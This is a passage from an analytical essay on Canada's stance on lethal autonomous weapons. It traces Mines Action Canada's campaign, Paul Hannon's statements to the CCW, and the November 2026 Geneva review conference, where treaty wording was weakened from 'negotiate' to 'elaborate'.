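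The nearest thing to a concrete result is a rule inside the defence department. Reevely (2026) reports in *For Canada, the march of the killer robots* that Canada's strategy for AI in defence allows minimal human involvement in low-risk uses, but that "applications involving lethal force must always retain the human in the loop". Keeping a human "in the loop" means that a person must authorise each use of force. Read literally, the rule is stricter than a ban on fully autonomous weapons, because it also excludes a machine that fires by itself while someone watches and can stop it.

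The rule may be weaker than it looks. Branka Marijan of Project Ploughshares told Reevely that AI can propose more targets than people have time to assess, so that a person approves each strike without really judging it. The rule is also only a department's strategy, which a later government could rewrite without asking Parliament.

It was already under pressure in March 2026. The Trump administration had barred the AI company Anthropic from US government business after it refused to let the Pentagon use its models in fully autonomous weapons. Daniel Araya of the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, thought competition between the United States and China made such weapons inevitable, but he wanted international limits on them and thought Canada should mediate. Reevely asked Cohere, Canada's leading AI company, whether it would insist on contract terms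 keeping its tools out of autonomous weapons, and a spokesperson did not answer directly. Clearpath had volunteered its position in 2014, when far less money was at stake.

Craig Martin, a legal scholar, called Canada's position "studied ambiguity" in a CIGI brief that July. He writes in his summary, *Policy Brief on Canada's Position on Autonomous Weapons*, that Canada has supported a ban in words but avoided concrete support for negotiating one, and has enacted no meaningful limits at home. By then, more than 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate from the draft text under discussion in Geneva. Martin urged Canada to support negotiations too, because the draft closely matched what Canada said it wanted. Mines Action Canada, now led by Erin Hunt, had backed such negotiations in 2025, when 42 states were calling for them.

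Seven countries formally proposed negotiations before the CCW's review conference in November 2026. Associated Press' *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) names them as Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. Canada, which had invited the world to sign a landmine treaty, was not among them. The conference agreed only to two more years of talks. The CCW works by consensus, so neither Canada nor the seven can have blocked that outcome.

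### The case for holding back

Some people who doubt that a treaty is needed worry about the weapons as much as the campaigners do. Leah West, a former Canadian Forces officer who teaches at Carleton University, thinks current systems are not ready to pick targets where civilians live. But she thinks the existing laws of war are adequate for holding people accountable. She told Reevely that whoever gives a machine the freedom to attack is responsible for what it does, even if they don't understand the system. She doubts that it matters whether a human is in the loop when only combatants are in range, and she expects more precise weapons to kill fewer innocent people.

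West's argument answers the worry that nobody would be to blame, but it is weaker against the objection that commanders don't know how much control the law requires of them before they launch. It also depends on armies obeying the law, and West conceded that an American strike on survivors of an attack on a boat off Venezuela had shaken her faith that they will. Hannon had spent years asking Canada to act before a catastrophe. West expects public pressure to produce some international limits eventually, though probably only after one has happened.

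On the military side, Shapiro warns that Canadian forces may one day face opponents whose weapons decide much faster than people can and need no rest or resupply. Weapons that work without a radio link might also help Canada defend remote places such as the Arctic. And Canada shares the air defence of North America with the United States through a joint command, NORAD, whose head had said by 2022 that he wanted more AI. If the Americans automate and Canada refuses, the two forces may find it harder to work together.

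This is a serious reason for caution, but it doesn't fully explain Canada's silence on negotiations. The seven included Belgium, a NATO member, and New Zealand, which shares intelligence with Canada and the United States. A state that joins negotiations can also argue for exceptions its forces need, and can decline to sign the resulting treaty. Canada went ahead with the landmine treaty in 1997 without the United States, although it gave up much less military capability then than it might under a ban on autonomous weapons.

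### Did the lobbying make a difference?

The best evidence that the campaign influenced the government is the wording of the 2019 mandate letter. The Liberals' 2015 promise used the diplomats' term, "Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems". In the letter, Trudeau wrote of a ban on the "development and use" of "fully autonomous" weapons, which is close to the campaign's wording. Liberals had also come to Hannon's breakfast in 2014, while in opposition, so the party had heard the campaign's case before it took office.

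But the timing makes it hard to give Mines Action Canada the credit. The breakfast, the petition, the researchers' letter and the Halifax talk had all happened by May 2018, when the government still called a ban premature. Something seems to have changed in the next nineteen months, and there are several possible causes. A poll described in OpenCanada's *Why ‘killer robots’ are neither feminist nor ethical* (2019) found that six in ten Canadians opposed developing the weapons and 15 per cent supported using them. The UN secretary-general was calling for a ban. The Liberals also lost their majority in October 2019 and needed votes from other parties, including the NDP, which had sent members to the breakfast.

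The researchers probably had more influence with Trudeau than a disarmament group did. Canada had been the first country to publish a national AI strategy, and the government wanted a reputation for using the technology responsibly. When Project Ploughshares welcomed the mandate letter in *Canada to support a ban on autonomous weapons*, it recalled the researchers' appeal and did not mention Mines Action Canada. Project Ploughshares was not neutral, since it had lobbied on the issue for years itself. The groups wanted the same thing and often worked together, so separating their effects may be impossible. It seems that Mines Action Canada helped keep the issue under discussion until a government was willing to take it up, and that no public evidence shows it was decisive.

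Its failure to get the instruction carried out is easier to explain. The landmine campaigners had also begun with little more than a minister's stated wish, but Lloyd Axworthy then became foreign minister and was willing to surprise Canada's allies. After 2019, Canada had three foreign ministers within two years, and none of them took up the ban as a personal cause.

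## What did Hannon argue at the UN, and what came of the talks?

The campaigners had to persuade other governments besides Canada's. The CCW had 128 member states by 2026, and any one of them could block a decision. Mines Action Canada has published two of the statements Hannon made to CCW meetings on autonomous weapons. In April 2016 he argued for a pre-emptive ban, and about four years later he described what a treaty should contain.

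### The 2016 statement

Diplomats were starting their third round of informal talks in April 2016. In the text Mines Action Canada (2016) published, Hannon asked them whether they wanted to live in a world where machines can decide to take a life. He called this unacceptable in war, and also in policing, border control and crowd control. The CCW deals with armed conflict, so a protocol to it would not obviously bind a police force.

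Hannon then addressed the worry that a ban would hold back useful research. At a workshop the week before, a senior executive from a robotics company had told Hannon's group that only a weapon needs to make a "kill or not kill" decision. Hannon concluded that a ban would not affect funding for artificial intelligence or robotics. Work on communications, encryption, virtual reality and sensors could continue, and would help rescue workers as well as soldiers who operate robots remotely.

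He was right that killing has no civilian use, but engineers can use almost entirely civilian parts to build a machine that decides to kill. The drone in the Zaporizhzhia strike ran its recognition software on a general-purpose computer. A program that finds propane tanks for a safety inspector does much the same work as one that finds them for a drone. The drone becomes a weapon when someone adds an explosive and an instruction to fly at whatever the software finds, and that instruction may be a small part of the code.

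In 2025, Hannon's successor, Erin Hunt, told diplomats that engineering students at the University of Ottawa had spent a term converting commercial "battle bots", which come with a turret that shoots pellets, to peaceful uses. She used the story, which Mines Action Canada published with her statement, to show that companies were making armed robots seem normal to students. It also suggests that people could easily convert peaceful robots into armed ones.

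A treaty could still spare civilian research by banning the weapon but not its parts. However, the parts would stay on sale and keep improving, so a government that wanted to cheat would find it easier every year. Hannon's claim about funding is also too strong, because he went on to say that a ban would let governments and companies direct investment towards technologies with civilian benefits. That would affect funding, though perhaps for the better.

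Hannon next argued that robots become less reliable as their surroundings become less predictable. Factory robots work well because little in a factory changes. Driverless cars face more surprises and so need far more testing. Combat is the least predictable setting of all, so he expected armed robots to fail more often there, but commanders need weapons they can rely on. He could have added that an enemy will also try to fool the machine. But if unreliability were the only problem, commanders would reject the weapons without a treaty. The argument for a ban is stronger when a failure would harm civilians and not the commander.

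Hannon's best argument was that three treaties banning weapons had entered into force in the previous twenty years, even though the general laws of war already covered all three weapons. He did not name them, but he must have meant blinding lasers, anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. His argument answers the governments that say autonomous weapons need no new law because existing law applies to them. A specific ban decides in advance whether a weapon is allowed, which a general rule against indiscriminate attacks leaves each army to judge for itself. The precedents show that states have banned weapons that existing law already covered, but they don't prove that autonomous weapons need a ban.

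Only the laser ban came out of the CCW. Governments negotiated the other two elsewhere, after the CCW failed to produce them. Hannon didn't dwell on that, since he was asking the CCW's review conference later that year to give a group of governmental experts a mandate to negotiate a protocol. The conference set up the group, but only to hold discussions.

### From a single ban to a treaty in three parts

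Hannon addressed that group by video link from Ottawa. Mines Action Canada gives no date for the statement. He quoted the mandate letter of December 2019, and the group first allowed remote participation in September 2020, so he most likely spoke at that session.

Hannon asked the group to add a work stream on moral and ethical concerns because he thought a technocratic debate was not enough. He said that "explainability", the ability to say why an algorithm produced a particular result, should never be a synonym for "ethical". Investigators could read the Zaporizhzhia drone's code, for example, which helped them work out what had happened but did not justify the attack. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the ICRC, made a similar argument, quoted in NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). She said that having an algorithm determine life-and-death decisions is "not something that you can fix with better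 technology".

Hannon then said it was time to negotiate a binding instrument, "either here or elsewhere", with three parts:

- a general obligation to keep meaningful human control over the use of force
- bans on those autonomous weapons that "by their nature pose fundamental moral or legal problems"
- positive obligations, meaning things states must do, to keep meaningful human control over all other weapons that select and engage targets

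The design came from the coalition, which had published the same elements in 2019. The campaign had demanded a comprehensive ban in 2013, but under the later plan some weapons that select and attack targets would remain legal. A navy could presumably keep a gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles, as long as its crew set limits on when and where it fires.

This made the proposal easier for governments to accept, because they would not have to give up every system with some autonomy. It also left them more to argue about, because Hannon did not say which weapons were bad enough to prohibit. States could adopt the ICRC's proposal to ban those that target people, but they would still have to agree on how much control is enough for the rest.

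### Twelve years of talks

The talks had begun in May 2014 with an informal meeting, and the expert group took over in 2017. Campaigners hoped for negotiations in 2019, but Russia blocked the consensus needed to open them, according to the Arms Control Association, a Washington research group. Israel and the United States also opposed negotiations. The states agreed to continue the talks.

The next review conference, in December 2021, ended much the same way. The Arms Control Association's *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons* reports that the experts had made significant progress towards outlining a measure, but Russia and other opponents stopped them from submitting a report on it. The conference agreed only to ten days of talks in 2022. Amnesty International UK's *Geneva* blamed Russian and American opposition and noted that both countries were investing heavily in the weapons.

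The group later received a mandate to work on "elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", wording repeated in the United Nations' *Provisional agenda* for the 2026 sessions. This let governments draft rules without saying whether they would be binding. When Hunt backed the 42 states calling for negotiations in 2025, she was as open as Hannon had been about where to hold them. She told the diplomats that it was for states to decide whether to go through the CCW "or another body". The CCW members' annual meeting that year lasted 31 minutes because delegations skipped the general debate and went straight to the final report, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*.

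In August 2026 Stop Killer Robots (2026) urged governments to ensure that the experts' draft was "only strengthened". But in September the United States and Russia got provisions deleted or weakened. One person familiar with the talks told the Washington Post that it was "death by a thousand paper cuts". *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) repeats the remark. Magnus Løvold writes for Lex International, a legal advocacy group that favours a treaty.

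### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

When the Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, it had two proposed timetables for a treaty. The seven countries that had formally asked for negotiations, including Austria and Brazil, proposed 25 days of talks in 2027, with a draft protocol ready by the end. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the committee on the subject, proposed 30 days over two years, with a draft by 2028.

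A treaty had wide support, though the published totals differ because they count different things. Stop Killer Robots says that 130 countries want new international rules, which must include some outside the CCW. Its mid-conference report is titled *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028*, reports that 163 countries voted in a UN General Assembly committee on 29 October for a resolution urging the CCW to move to negotiations on "an instrument", a term that does not commit anyone to binding law. The United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against, and nine countries abstained.

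Russia began obstructing the review conference the week before it opened, when it refused to accept the agendas of two other CCW meetings unless observer organisations spoke only at the end of the day and "in a non-politicised manner". According to *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026), Russia was targeting the European Union, which had used its speaking time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. On Monday Russia blocked the review conference's agenda too. The United States then proposed spending five years discussing non-binding guidelines.

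Supporters of a treaty then kept weakening their text in the hope that Russia and the United States would accept it, according to the most detailed account of the talks, Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026).

| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate"; "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
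| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", a term few delegates seemed to understand |
| Friday night | "An instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2.00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, about 3.30 | "Elaborate" in place of "negotiate", and no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

The conference adopted the last version before dawn on 21 November. States now have until 2028 to produce something by consensus, but have not agreed that it will be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" while conceding that the glass might be half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The ICRC regretted the outcome and repeated its call for a binding treaty.

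The verb may matter less than the fight over it suggests. In 2019 the General Assembly, at Russia's urging, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and states adopted one in 2024. But that committee's mandate specified a convention, while the 2026 mandate refers only to an "instrument". Experts had also been told to "elaborate" proposals by consensus after the 2021 conference, and no treaty resulted.

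Russia's foreign ministry spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, gave timing as the reason, saying it was "premature" to argue that the time had come for restrictions or prohibitions, as quoted in Associated Press' *UN-backed talks consider possible rules on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Canada had also called a ban premature in 2018, arguing that the technology did not exist. By 2026 Russia had apparently used it in Ukraine. Russia's chief delegate also reportedly said that Moscow had not authorised him to agree to "negotiations" of any kind.

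The United States preferred voluntary guidelines. The Associated Press reports that both countries wanted to limit any curbs on developing and deploying the weapons, which is probably the main reason. Some of the reluctant military powers argued that existing humanitarian law was enough. Hannon had tried to answer that objection ten years earlier.

Russia seems to have been more obstructive than the United States. Diplomats told the Guardian that the Russians were filibustering while the Americans were looking for a text everyone could accept, according to a summary in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). But the same summary lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey among the countries that resisted a binding law. Russia's objections may have spared some of them having to block one themselves.

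### "They do not lead through the CCW"

That evening a comment appeared under Løvold's article in Paul Hannon's name, presumably written by him. According to the comment, the CCW "has achieved nothing of substance since 1995" because its interpretation of consensus gives every state a veto, and paths to a treaty remain, "but they do not lead through the CCW".

The claim about 1995, the year of the blinding laser protocol, is too sweeping. In 1996 CCW members tightened their rules on mines and booby traps, and in 2003 they adopted a protocol on explosive remnants of war, which requires its members to help clear unexploded munitions after the fighting ends. Hannon spent much of his career on that problem. The United States, Russia and China have joined both agreements, but none has joined the Ottawa Treaty. Hannon could reply that the 1996 rules were so weak that campaigners secured a ban outside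 the CCW. An accurate version of the claim would be that the CCW has not banned a weapon since 1995 or adopted a new protocol since 2003.

His explanation is also incomplete, because members already worked by consensus when they made those agreements. They now use it differently. Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, whom Løvold quotes, writes that consensus has shifted "from an aspiration to a requirement without which action is impossible". In 1995 the states that disliked the laser ban mostly kept quiet, whereas in November 2026 Russia was willing to hold up whole meetings over when the European Union could speak.

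### Where else could states negotiate?

One alternative is the UN General Assembly, where every UN member has a seat and no state has a veto. Egypt, which is not a full member of the CCW, could negotiate there on equal terms. Egyptian delegates shouted at the chair in Geneva on the final day, when the exclusion of non-members from the negotiations led to a protest. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria used the consensus rule to block the Arms Trade Treaty at a UN conference, and the Assembly adopted it by vote a few days later.

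Project Ploughshares' *The Machines Aren't Waiting* describes the Assembly as more flexible than the CCW and as an additional venue for moral and political pressure. The October vote suggests that a majority might be available, but those 163 governments were asking the CCW to negotiate, and some might not vote to move the subject elsewhere.

The other route, which the landmine campaigners took, is for willing governments to negotiate among themselves and invite others to join. Grete Herlofson, secretary-general of the Norwegian Red Cross, called for such a "parallel process" just before the conference. Afterwards the Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) urged states to take the issue "to an assembly where their voices will be heard". Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch told the Guardian that states can negotiate a treaty within 15 months,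 about as long as the Ottawa Process took. This route needs a government prepared to host the talks and displease its allies, as Canada was in 1996.

The objection to both routes is that the states building the weapons could stay away. The General Assembly authorised the negotiations that produced the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. A treaty on autonomous weapons without Russia, the United States or Israel would leave their armed forces legally free to use them. The CCW's advantage is that a protocol there would have those countries' agreement, but for now they will agree only to discussions.

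Campaigners reply that a ban can create a stigma that affects even countries outside it, and their best evidence is the United States' long restraint on landmines. The Future of Life Institute adds that disarmament has succeeded before "during times of deep geopolitical adversity". But stigma depends on other governments being willing to object, and it would be weaker if major US allies stayed out too. Britain, France and Germany all signed the landmine treaty in 1997, but in Geneva in 2026 they preferred a non-binding agreement.
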